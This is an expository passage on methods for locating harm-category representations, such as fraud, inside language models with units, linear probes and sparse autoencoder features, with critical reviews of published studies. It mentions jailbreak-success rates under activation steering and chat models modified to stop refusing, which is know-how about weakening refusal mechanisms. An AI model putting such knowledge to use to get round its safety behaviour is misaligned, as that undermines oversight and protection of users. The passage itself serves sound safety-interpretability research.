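In a class hierarchy, whatever is true of all animals is true of all dogs. These taxonomies don't support that inference. MLCommons lists arson as a nonviolent crime and puts nonviolent crimes among the nonphysical hazards, which it describes as unlikely to cause physical harm. A reasoner that read both links as subclass relations (⊑) would conclude that arson is unlikely to cause physical harm. The grouping may still be convenient for MLCommons's purpose, which was to report a chatbot's results.

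Sibling categories can also overlap. In SALAD-Bench, "malicious use" includes fraud and "socioeconomic harms" includes risky financial practices, so a request for help with an investment scam could reasonably go under either. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) reports an attempt to make the categories mutually exclusive. In the next version, Ghosh and colleagues told annotators that a response might break the rules of several categories and that they didn't need to decide which.

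A researcher may not consider every category in AIR 2024 harmful. The taxonomy's sources include Chinese rules against "subverting state power", and AIR 2024 notes that forcing companies to avoid such risks amounts to censorship. A researcher who used all 314 categories as examples of harm would train a detector partly on political dissent.

Practical needs also shape the categories. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) merges the 12 MLCommons hazards into seven categories so that each has enough training examples. If a model has no unit for one of those seven, the reason may be that the category combines several hazards.

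Several separate labels may suit harm better than one tree. *ATBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, gives each unsafe case separate labels for the source of the risk, how the agent went wrong and the resulting harm. *DailySafe* (2026) sorts its cases by what the user is doing, such as storing food or managing medication, and records the danger separately. A researcher can then compare dangerous and safe cases of the same activity, which is the most important comparison in a test of harm.

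### Choosing the examples

The positives for a fraud test are requests for help with fraud, preferably from more than one collection, so that they can't be identified by the writing style of a single collection. SALAD-Bench has at least 200 questions in each of its 66 categories. Three language models assigned the questions taken from public datasets to categories, and a label was kept only if all three agreed. Their labels matched human ones 94.3% of the time, so even a perfect fraud unit would seem to make a few mistakes.

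Li and colleagues filtered out harmless questions, so the negative examples have to come from elsewhere. Each group below rules out a different explanation of why a unit activates.

| Negatives | Example | If the unit activates for these too, it may track |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests | A request for a recipe | Almost any request |
| Sibling categories | Requests for help with theft or hacking | Help with crime in general |
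| Harmless texts on the same subject | A report of a fraud trial, a history of pyramid schemes | The topic of fraud |
| Harmless requests in the same form | A harmful request with a harmless object put in | A style of asking |
| Alarming words in a harmless sense | "How to kill a Python process" | Particular words |

For a category such as self-harm or drugs, the harmless texts on the same subject should include medical ones.

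In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) used the last two groups to test probes for malicious requests. They had a language model turn "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread" to keep the form of the request while removing the harm.

Comparing harmful requests with ordinary ones isn't enough, because a detector for words such as "scam" could tell them apart. Suppose 90 of 100 fraud requests contain such a word, and none of 100 recipe requests do. The detector sorts 190 of the 200 texts correctly, or 95%. If we replace the recipe requests with 100 news reports about fraud, 85 of which contain such a word, the detector gets 90 requests and 15 reports right, or 52.5%, which is hardly better than guessing.

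In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained a probe for each of 55 subcategories of harm, using ten harmful prompts for each and ten everyday prompts as the safe baseline. Because the baseline included no prompts from other harm subcategories, a probe for employment scams could do well by detecting harmful requests of any kind.

Another approach is to build each negative example from a positive one. Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Safe-SAIL*, had a language model rewrite each harmful query to remove the harmful concept while changing as little else as possible. They then looked for sparse autoencoder features that activated on the original but not on the rewrite. Suppose that, out of 200 pairs, a feature activates on both versions in 90, on only the original in 60, and on only the rewrite in 10. The share of pairs in which it activates on only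 the original is 60/200 = 0.30. Its recall is 150/200 = 0.75, and its precision, counting every activation on a rewrite as a false positive, is 150/250 = 0.60.

Pairs control well for length and wording. But removing the concept of fraud from a request usually removes the subject too, so pairs can't replace the news reports and histories.

The number of positives matters as much as the total. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat units, features and probes alike as functions that give each input a number. If a share ρ of *n* inputs show the concept, then with probability at least 1 − δ the measured AUC is off by no more than

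√( ln(2/δ) / (2ρ(1 − ρ)n) ).

To get an estimate within 0.1 of the true value with 95% probability, a researcher needs about 740 texts if half of them are fraud requests, but about 185,000 if only one in a thousand is. Collecting a balanced set takes much less work, but the share of detections that are correct will not be the same in real traffic, where fraud is rare.

### Searching the units

The researcher sets aside some of the texts, records every unit's activation on the rest, and calculates each unit's AUC. An unbalanced set of texts can inflate coverage but not AUC.

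Suppose the layer has 100,000 units and none of them has anything to do with fraud. The researcher runs a Mann–Whitney test on each unit and keeps those with a p-value below 0.05. A useless unit passes with a probability of 5%, so the expected number of false hits is

100,000 × 0.05 = 5,000.

This is only an average. Units in the same layer tend to rise and fall together, so the actual number could be much lower or higher.

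Neuroscientists know the problem from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the researchers had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests.

The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the limit by the number of tests. Here a unit would need a p-value of at most 0.05/100,000 = 0.0000005. The chance of any false hit is then at most 5%, but the rule may discard real hits. *Why, When and How to Adjust Your P Values?* gives an example with ten genes, of which four pass without a correction and two pass with Bonferroni's. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which Kendiukhov used for his gene classes, would keep three.

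With 100,000 units, the Benjamini–Hochberg limit for the 300th-smallest p-value is 0.05 × 300/100,000 = 0.00015. If that p-value is at or below the limit, the 300 units with the smallest p-values all pass, and about 15 of them will have passed by chance. That is acceptable for choosing candidates for further testing, but a published claim about a single unit should meet the stricter rule.

No unit can pass the stricter rule on a small set of examples. With ten positives and ten negatives, even a unit that separates them perfectly has a two-sided p-value of about 0.00001, which is 20 times too high. Passing requires at least 13 of each. With 200 of each, a unit passes if its AUC is above roughly 0.65.

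Another way to correct for the search is to shuffle the labels. The researcher randomly reassigns the "positive" and "negative" labels to the texts, repeats the whole search and records the best AUC of any unit. After 1,000 shuffles, the researcher checks whether the best unit in the real search beats at least 95% of these results. This accounts for both the number of units and the correlations between their activations.

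These corrections don't remove confounds. If the negatives are recipes, a unit that responds to the word "scam" will have a tiny p-value and pass every correction. The researcher should therefore test the surviving units on the texts set aside earlier, and ideally on texts from a collection not used in the search. Results should be reported separately for each group of negatives, because an average can look excellent when most of the negatives are recipes, even if the unit activates on every report of a fraud trial. The positives should also have separate rates for phishing, investment scams and false invoices, in case the unit covers only one of them or a narrower feature has absorbed the others.

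### Probing the layer and changing the unit

Whether or not the search finds a unit, the next step is to train a linear probe on the whole layer, because weak signals in many units can add up to a strong one. The probe should use the same positive and negative examples as the search.

Its accuracy needs comparing with two baselines. One is a program that only counts words, such as the naive Bayes classifier that Wang, Wei and colleagues used. If it separates the texts as well as the probe does, the test gives no evidence that the layer contains anything beyond the vocabulary of the request. The other is the same network with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a formula for this comparison. If *r* out of B random networks do at least as well as the trained one, then

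p = (1 + r) / (B + 1).

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.048, and with 100 it is about 0.0099. One of the paper's experiments trained probes on BERT, an older language model, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The probes beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but at no layer did they do significantly better than probes on the 100 random copies. Strict comparisons like this often change the result. *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (2026) tested 141 hypotheses about models of biological data, and at least 15 large effects disappeared.

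The last step is to change the unit's activation, or the activations along the probe's direction, and see whether the model's behaviour changes. To be convincing, the effect should be larger for fraud than for sibling categories and ordinary requests. It should also be larger than the effect of an equal change to a randomly chosen unit, because any large enough disturbance can alter a model's output.

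If switching off a unit changes nothing, the model may still use that unit. Suppose units A and B both signal fraud and the model reacts if either one is active. Switching off only one has no effect, because the other is enough. Switching off both together would reveal their role, but the researcher has to know about both.

### Positive controls

The checks so far guard against false positives. A search can also miss something that is there, and a *positive control* shows how likely that is. *The controls that got out of control*, an essay on laboratory experiments, describes a positive control as a treatment already known to produce the expected outcome. If it doesn't produce that outcome, something is wrong with the experiment.

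For fraud, the control should be a concept that is just as hard to find. "French text" would be too easy. "Requests for help with a tax return" is closer, because it also concerns money, depends on what the writer wants and has look-alikes, such as news about taxes. If the model reliably helps with the requests but only discusses the news, it must distinguish between them somewhere. The control should have the same number of examples as fraud and the same groups of negatives.

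The model may not encode the concept at layer 20, though, even if it does so elsewhere. A planted signal avoids this uncertainty. The researcher adds a known amount to one unit's recorded activations on the positives and checks whether the search finds that unit. With 200 positives, 200 negatives and Bonferroni's limit, the search would nearly always find a unit with a true AUC of 0.70, but only about one time in twenty would it find one with an AUC of 0.60. A negative result would then rule out a strong fraud unit but not a weak one.

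*SeqMaestro* (2026), a program for studying DNA and RNA sequences, similarly makes up labels that depend on five known features and checks that its tests recover them. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) used planted signals before reporting that a language model lacked an unusual kind of curvature. The researchers constructed a direction with that curvature, for which the correct reading was 4, and their instrument returned 4.00. They treated a reading of 2 everywhere in the model as evidence that the curvature was absent only after this check.

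A control usually gives a rate. In *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), a test of sparse autoencoder features detected 79% of its control signals in one layer of a small language model and all of them in another. It couldn't test 191 features because their concepts appeared too rarely in the test data. For 118 of those features, the concept was the "send" in "Townsend", which came from a single article.

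The rate determines how much a negative result is worth. Suppose a researcher thinks it equally likely that layer 20 does or doesn't have a fraud unit. The search finds units for nine out of ten control concepts known to have one, and it gives a false hit 5% of the time. If it finds nothing for fraud, the chance that there is a fraud unit after all falls from 50% to

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.95) = 10%.

If the search had found only three of the ten controls, the chance would have been 0.7/(0.7 + 0.95) = 42%, so the researcher would have learned very little from the negative result.

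### Reading the results

The label "requests for help with fraud" is justified, for inputs like those in the test, if a unit passes the corrected search and then activates for new fraud requests but not for theft requests, trial reports or harmless requests in the same form. If the unit also activates for theft and hacking requests, "help with crime" is a better label, even if no taxonomy has that category. If it activates for trial reports, it tracks fraud as a topic, and calling it a harm unit would be a mistake. The intervention is still needed to test whether the model uses the unit.

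If a unit is labelled with a harm category but a probe for that category fails, either the probe's training went wrong or the label is a false positive. The probe could have matched the unit's performance by putting all its weight on that unit.

If a probe detects a category but no unit is labelled with it, the category is often a distributed concept, but the model may also not have the category at all. Suppose one unit takes the value 1 for any text about fraud and another takes the value 1 for any request for help with a crime. A probe that adds them gets 2 for a request for help with fraud, 1 for a report on a fraud trial, 1 for a request for help with theft and 0 for a recipe. With a cut-off at 1.5, the probe identifies requests for help with fraud perfectly. The layer contains the topic and the intent, but the probe combined them. Accuracy alone can't distinguish this case from one where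 the model itself treats fraud requests as a group. Intervening on the probe's direction can't fully settle the question either, because it changes both units.

If there is neither a label nor a working probe, the conclusion depends on the controls. If the controls also fail, the researcher has learned only that the test doesn't work. If they succeed, there is fair evidence that a linear probe can't read the category from layer 20 at the last token. The category may still be present in another layer, at an earlier token, or in a pattern that needs a curved boundary.

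The model may also divide the subject differently from the taxonomy. It might group phishing with impersonation and investment scams with bad financial advice. No unit or direction would then match "fraud" well, even though the model would have a concept for every case the category covers. It could still behave like a model with a single fraud unit, refusing all of these requests or helping with all of them.

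## What studies of harm categories inside language models found

Nobody seems to have published a study that applies concept induction over a class hierarchy to a harm category. In November 2026, Dalal and colleagues reviewed earlier uses of concept induction on hidden units, and every network they listed was an image classifier. Das and colleagues labelled the units of a text classifier, but the classifier sorted news items, and they looked up words in WordNet instead of running concept induction.

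The nearest evidence comes from other methods. Some researchers label the features of sparse autoencoders with harm categories from a short list. *ConceptGuard* (2025), for instance, uses eight categories, which GPT-4.1 generated from the labels of existing test prompts, and a feature can belong to several of them. Others train linear probes to detect harmful requests of one kind or of any kind. None of them uses "is a kind of" links to choose a label. Their results can still show whether language models contain the information needed for such a label, at least in open models with up to 32 billion weights, which are small by current standards.

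### Features for sensitive subjects

Weng and colleagues published descriptions of 1,758 features from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small chat model from Alibaba. The features cover pornography, politics, violence and terror. They come from Top-K autoencoders with 20,480 features each, trained on five layers spread through the model.

The number of safety-related features found in a model depends heavily on the autoencoder. Weng and colleagues varied how many features could be active at once in layer 17 and counted the safety-related ones.

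| Active features | Reconstruction error | Safety features found |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.0346 | 366 |
| 200 | 0.0191 | 1,160 |
| 500 | 0.0125 | 775 |
| 1,000 | 0.0061 | 264 |
| 2,000 | 0.0004 | 0 |

The autoencoder that reproduced the activations best had no safety features. Weng and colleagues preferred a setting of 200 because it produced the most safety features. That choice makes sense for building a catalogue, but it makes their count of 1,758 a poor estimate of how many harm concepts the model has.

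A feature qualified for a category if it activated on more than 20% of the category's queries and more than 75% of its activations came from those queries rather than from the rewrites without the harmful concept. With 200 pairs, a feature that activated on 41 originals and 13 rewrites would qualify, even though it missed about four fifths of the category's queries. Weng and colleagues accept this because they expect each feature to cover something narrower than the category.

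The rewrites are the only negatives in this test, so what they change affects which features are chosen. One published pair filed under terror describes a shooting game in which terrorists have taken over a military camp, and the rewrite changes the terrorists to enemy forces. Neither text contains a harmful request, so a feature that separates them responds to terrorism as a subject. In a pair filed under politics, the rewrite replaces a member of a church that the dataset lists as a cult with a Baptist, and the rest of the text is a request for a programming question. In the notation of the previous section, features chosen this way may match ∃mentions.Terrorism without matching ∃asksForHelpWith.Terrorism.

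DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, wrote each description from texts at several levels of the feature's activation. To score a description, the researchers gave it to another model along with new texts cut into eight pieces, and the model predicted which pieces would activate the feature. The score is the correlation between these predictions and the real activations. Predicting by piece cost about 55% less than predicting for every token, and the two kinds of score correlated at 0.8.

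DeepSeek-R1's descriptions had an average score of 0.33, and 80% of them scored above 0.2, the level at which Weng and colleagues consider a feature interpretable. Both values are low. The score is a correlation, and its square is the share of variation that the guesses account for, which is about 11% at 0.33 and 4% at 0.2. The score also depends on which model writes the description. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 0.29, and QwQ-32B, another reasoning model, averaged 0.19.

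The features divide their subjects very finely. Weng and colleagues found 309 features for pornography alone, including separate ones for website addresses, content tags, slang and Chinese-language titles. The features seem to follow the forms that such material takes in text, whereas harm taxonomies group it by the kind of harm and have no class for website addresses.

Even a detailed catalogue can have gaps. Weng and colleagues asked the model about the main function of 20 adult websites and compared its answers with the activity of three features for adult content. The features were generally active for sites that the model identified as adult. They hardly responded to OnlyFans, although the model identified it as adult just as confidently, so the model must have relied on something else. A researcher who treated the three features as the model's concept of adult websites would have predicted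 the wrong answer for OnlyFans.

### Fifty-five probes and one direction

Shah and colleagues used a taxonomy of 11 harm categories, each divided into five subcategories. They trained 55 probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mainly on the output of its attention blocks, the parts of each layer that move information between tokens. The probes had an average accuracy of 0.90 on test data from the same collections as the training data.

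On new data, 100 harmful prompts from another collection and 100 school mathematics problems, the average was 0.65, compared with 0.50 for guessing. A prompt counted as harmful if any of the 55 probes flagged it. Since harmful requests and school mathematics have so little in common, 0.65 is a poor result, although the middle layers did better than the first and last ones.

The 0.90 is also less reliable than it looks, because the test set was small. Each probe had only 20 prompts, and the researchers kept a tenth of the data for testing, which amounts to two prompts. They trained on individual tokens, so there were more than two test examples, but tokens from the same prompt have a lot in common. If the split put tokens from one prompt in both the training and test sets, the test was even easier.

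Shah and colleagues then compared the directions of the 55 probes. They put the weight vectors side by side in a matrix and calculated its singular values, σ₁, σ₂ and so on, from largest to smallest. The share of the vectors' total squared length that lies along one common direction is

σ₁² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σ₅₅²).

In every layer but one, this share was at least 95%. If all the vectors had the same length, two typical probes would be about 18° apart. Shah and colleagues conclude that harmfulness takes up little more than a single direction in the model.

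The way they trained the probes could produce the same result. All the harmful questions came from one collection, and all the harmless prompts came from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. Suppose the average activations are q + c_k for the questions in subcategory *k*, where q is common to the whole collection and c_k belongs to that subcategory, and e for the everyday prompts. A simple probe points along the difference between the averages:

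w_k = (q − e) + c_k.

All 55 probes contain q − e, which may represent harm or a difference in style between the two collections. Suppose q − e has length 4, every c_k has length 1, and all of them are at right angles to each other. The shared direction then accounts for 16/17, or 94%, of each probe's squared length, so the probes would look almost identical even though the model distinguished all 55 subcategories.

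Some of the details fit this explanation. One of the subcategories is tax planning, and its probe points in nearly the same direction as those for weapons and racial hatred. Shah and colleagues also ran some of the probes on 300 other texts and listed the ten words with the highest scores. The lists for "weapon" and "data theft" share nine words, including "Talal", "Halifax", "spokesman", "precise" and "the". Only the tenth word differs, "terrorism" in one list and "hardware" in the other. The lists even come from different layers. (In prompts chosen to suit the probes, more sensible words such as "attack" and "chemical" did score highly.)

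When the researchers grouped the probe directions by similarity, the groups also matched the taxonomy's 11 upper-level categories no better than chance. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, the average was 0.0003 and the best of the 32 layers reached 0.072. With ten prompts per subcategory, much of the difference between two probes may be noise, so this result doesn't show that the model lacks the categories.

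Two further experiments would help. One is to train 55 probes for harmless subjects, such as gardening and chess, against the same everyday prompts. If their directions also collapse into one, the collapse has nothing to do with harm. The other is to train each probe against the remaining 54 subcategories, so that q appears on both sides and cancels out.

Shah and colleagues removed each probe's direction from the activations and trained a new probe on what was left. The new probes averaged 0.87 accuracy, hardly lower than before, so no single direction held all the information that separated the two sets of prompts. But the new probes also pointed in nearly the same direction as one another, and they used the same everyday prompts, so the same doubt applies to them.

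### Detecting harm of any kind

Other researchers leave out the categories and train one detector for all harmful requests. They get much better results but face similar problems. Every prompt in AdvBench, a popular collection of harmful prompts, ends with a full stop, while almost none of Alpaca's do. A detector that used only the last character would have an AUC above 0.99. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, noticed this and removed the final punctuation first.

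Llorente-Saguer studied 12 models from four families, each with 0.5 to 1.3 billion weights. In each model, 100 harmful and 100 everyday prompts were enough to find a direction that separated new harmful prompts from harmless ones, with an average AUC of 0.982. The test included two collections of harmful prompts not used in training, and safe prompts from XSTest, which use alarming words in harmless senses. The average AUC against those safe prompts was at least 0.975 for every source of harmful prompts.

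A detector with an AUC this high can still raise many false alarms. With the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless prompts, the detector caught 80% of the harmful ones. If one request in a thousand were harmful, only about 7% of the flagged requests would be harmful.

The most useful result for labelling is that the direction a probe finds changes with how the activations are read. Llorente-Saguer read the activations of four chat models in two ways, taking either each unit's highest value over the whole prompt or only its value at the last token. The two methods gave directions about 73° apart on average, yet each direction also worked on activations read the other way, with AUCs from 0.906 to 0.996. Llorente-Saguer concludes that a probe's direction suits one way of reading the activations and should not be taken for the model's own harm feature. An angle of 73° still indicates a fair amount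 of overlap, since two random directions in a space with a thousand dimensions are nearly always within 5° of a right angle.

Like Shah and colleagues, Llorente-Saguer removed the direction and looked for another, but got a very different result. For one way of reading the activations, the AUC fell to 0.60 on average. This drop follows largely from the method, though Llorente-Saguer takes it as evidence that the harm signal is concentrated in one direction. The removed direction was the difference between the average harmful prompt and the average harmless one. Removing it makes the two averages identical in the training data, so any linear score has the same average for harmful and harmless training prompts. Shah and colleagues removed the direction of a trained classifier, which generally leaves some of the difference between the averages.

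XSTest also contains harmful prompts, which use the same alarming words as the safe ones. Llorente-Saguer took the harmful prompts from other collections, so a detector could still have used differences in style between the collections. Tsatsos (2026) used both halves of XSTest in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* and tested each probe on types of prompt it had not been trained on. In four models with 7 to 32 billion weights, the probes' AUCs were 0.15 to 0.20 higher than that of a classifier that used only the text. This is good evidence that the activations contain more information than the request's vocabulary.

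On prompts from other sources, the advantage shrank to between 0.03 and 0.20. The probes also flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that sounded harmful, so Tsatsos concludes that they partly detect whether a prompt sounds harmful. Tsatsos also reports that Wang, Wei and colleagues had earlier tested probes for malicious requests and found that classifiers that counted words did as well as the probes, and that both failed on new kinds of data.

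A detector can also combine units from many layers. In *LLM Safety From Within*, Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on each layer with a penalty that pushes most of its weights to zero. They kept the units with the largest weights, which they call safety neurons, and trained a small network on the kept units from all layers. On seven collections of harmful and safe texts, this network's average F1 was between 85.6 and 86.7, depending on the language model. Guard models, which developers train specifically to flag harmful text, scored between 70.7 and 83.4.

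That comparison favours the new detector, because it had trained on other examples from the same seven collections, while the guard models were used as released. A fairer test used written reasoning from other language models, which the detector had not trained on. The detector still scored higher, by an average of 11.2 points for the 8-billion-weight models.

The number of units matters more here than the score. In Llama 3.2 1B, Jiao and colleagues could choose from 32,706 units. The F1 was 84.0 with 571 of them and 85.8 with 4,214, and using more didn't help. They describe the information as concentrated in a sparse set of neurons, and 571 is less than 2% of the total. But the concept is still distributed across hundreds of units, and nobody has shown that any one of them should be labelled "harm". The penalty also tends to keep one unit from a group that rise and fall together and drop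 the others, so the choice of units may be partly arbitrary.

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, used features from public autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models instead of units. They added up each feature's activations over a text and recorded only whether the total exceeded 1. A linear classifier used these yes-or-no values to detect harmful prompts, attempts to get round a model's rules, and toxic comments in five languages. It achieved an F1 above 0.8 and often did better than a classifier based on word counts and a probe on the model's activations. However, the probe used only the last token, while the features came from the whole text, which may account for some of the difference.

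Classifiers trained on English comments worked somewhat less well in the other languages, so at least some of the useful features depend on the language. Since a classifier can draw on thousands of features at once, its success is no evidence that any single feature matches a harm category. Gallifant and colleagues tested only two-way distinctions, such as toxic or not toxic. Jiao and colleagues also tested only a two-way distinction, merging the categories in their collections into "harmful" and "safe" and leaving finer distinctions to future work.

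### What is left after removing general harm

*The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of specific categories. (This is a different group from the one that estimated directions for WordNet classes.) They used the same 11 categories as Shah and colleagues but with much better negative examples. For each category, they wrote 100 pairs of prompts that match in subject and form but differ in intent. For example, one fraud prompt is about how to claim somebody's tax refund with a stolen identity document, and its partner is about how to file for one's own.

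For each category *c*, they calculated v_c, the average difference in activations between the harmful and harmless prompts. A further 100 pairs from all categories gave v_g, the direction of harm in general. They then removed the general part from each category's direction:

r_c = v_c − (v_c · u) u,

where u is v_g scaled to length 1. What is left, r_c, is at right angles to general harm. If the model represents harm only in general, r_c should contain nothing but the subject of the category and some noise.

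Park and colleagues gave the model a harmless request, added r_c to its activations as it read, and asked it whether the request could cause harm. The effect varied a lot between categories.

| Effect on the model's judgement | Categories |
|---|---|
| Largest | Hate, harassment and violence; adult content |
| Smaller | Child abuse; physical harm; illegal activity; privacy violation |
| Weak or none | Malware; economic harm; fraud and deception; political campaigning; tailored financial advice |

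The categories ranked in almost the same order in three chat models with 7 to 9 billion weights, from Google, Meta and Alibaba, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.97. So the pattern is probably not an accident of one model's training.

A possible explanation is that hate speech and pornography are recognizable from their content, while fraud depends on what someone intends to do with an invoice or a tax form. Once the general signal of bad intent is removed, the model's remaining representation of fraud may cover only money and paperwork. The bottom group also contains some doubtful harms, such as the taxonomy's subcategories for retirement planning and lobbying, which the model may be correct not to represent as harmful.

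Even the large effects may not be purely specific to a category. Park and colleagues found that adding r_c in one layer usually made the activations in later layers more similar to general harm, and more so than adding random directions did. The hate direction could therefore work by activating the general harm signal in later layers. The researchers did not compare r_c with random directions for the model's judgements, so it is unclear how much of the change in those judgements comes from disturbing the activations at all. The estimate of v_g is also imprecise because it comes from only 100 pairs, and any error in it leaves some general harm in r_c.

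The evidence for a general harm signal is much stronger than the evidence for separate signals for each category. Detectors for harm in general work in many models and on several collections. The results from Shah and colleagues' category probes don't show whether the probes detect a category or only the difference between its prompts and everyday ones. The better-matched pairs suggest specific signals for some categories but hardly any for fraud. None of these tests compared fraud requests with both theft requests and news reports about fraud, so none could have justified the label "requests for help with fraud".

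### Detecting harm and acting on it

Llorente-Saguer studied 12 models, including four chat models that other people had modified to stop refusing harmful requests. The harm directions worked about as well in these four as in the original versions, with AUCs within 0.003. A model can therefore carry the information that a request is harmful and still comply.

When Shah and colleagues removed all 55 probe directions from the activations, the number of safe responses to 100 harmful prompts rose only from 89 to 91. The model's behavior evidently didn't depend on those directions, perhaps because the activations held the same information elsewhere, as the second set of probes suggests. Pushing the activations strongly away from the shared direction had a larger effect on Llama, reducing the success rate of an automated attack from 94% to 50%. In a second model, Qwen2-7B, the attack succeeded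 every time with or without the push. An equal push in a random direction would be a useful comparison.

Park and colleagues also found that making a model judge more requests harmful did not necessarily make it refuse more of them. In Alibaba's model, adding the hate direction raised the share of harmless requests that the model judged harmful by 60.6 percentage points, but the model refused only 1.0% of them. The direction for illegal activity raised harmful judgements by 5.1 points but led to refusals in 7.1% of cases. Labelling both directions "harm" would hide this difference.

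For single features, the evidence is mostly correlational. Weng and colleagues gave their model the same request, about selling a child for sexual abuse, in two languages, and the model refused in only one. Features described as sexual exploitation and trafficking were weaker when it failed to refuse, with one falling from 0.47 to 0.18. That fits the idea that the model uses these features to refuse, but translation changes nearly every activation, and the comparison covers only one request. In a small trial, they also changed some features directly, and the model's behaviour changed in the expected direction. They describe this as only partial support and say that a systematic test is still needed.

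Ganguli and Moraffah (2026), in *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?*, looked for the parts of a model that affect its response to a harmful prompt. They ran six models on harmful prompts and on versions made harmless by changing a few words. Then they repeated the harmful run while replacing one part's activations with those from the harmless run. The effect of part M is

effect(M) = |P_harmful − P_harmless| − |P_replaced − P_harmless|,

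where each P is the set of probabilities for the next token and |P − Q| adds up the differences over all tokens. A positive effect means that the replacement brought the model's output closer to the harmless case.

Replacing late layers had the largest positive effects. Most of the effect in those layers came from the MLP blocks, which process each token separately, and it reached about 0.15 in one model. Replacing attention blocks mostly had very little effect. These effects aren't necessarily about harm, because the two prompts also differ in subject, which by itself changes which token is likely to come next.

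When Ganguli and Moraffah replaced small groups of neighbouring units, the effects were on the order of 0.0001, and no group had a statistically significant effect. They nevertheless conclude that a very sparse set of neurons controls harmful output. The results fit the opposite conclusion, that many units each contribute a little, at least as well. A layer with 2,048 values contains 1,024 pairs of neighbours, and if each pair contributed 0.0001, together they would contribute about 0.1, which is close to the effect of a whole block. The researchers also assumed that units with related functions sit next to each other, an assumption they say future work should drop. If a few important units exist but are scattered across the layer, replacing neighbours would never change them all at once.
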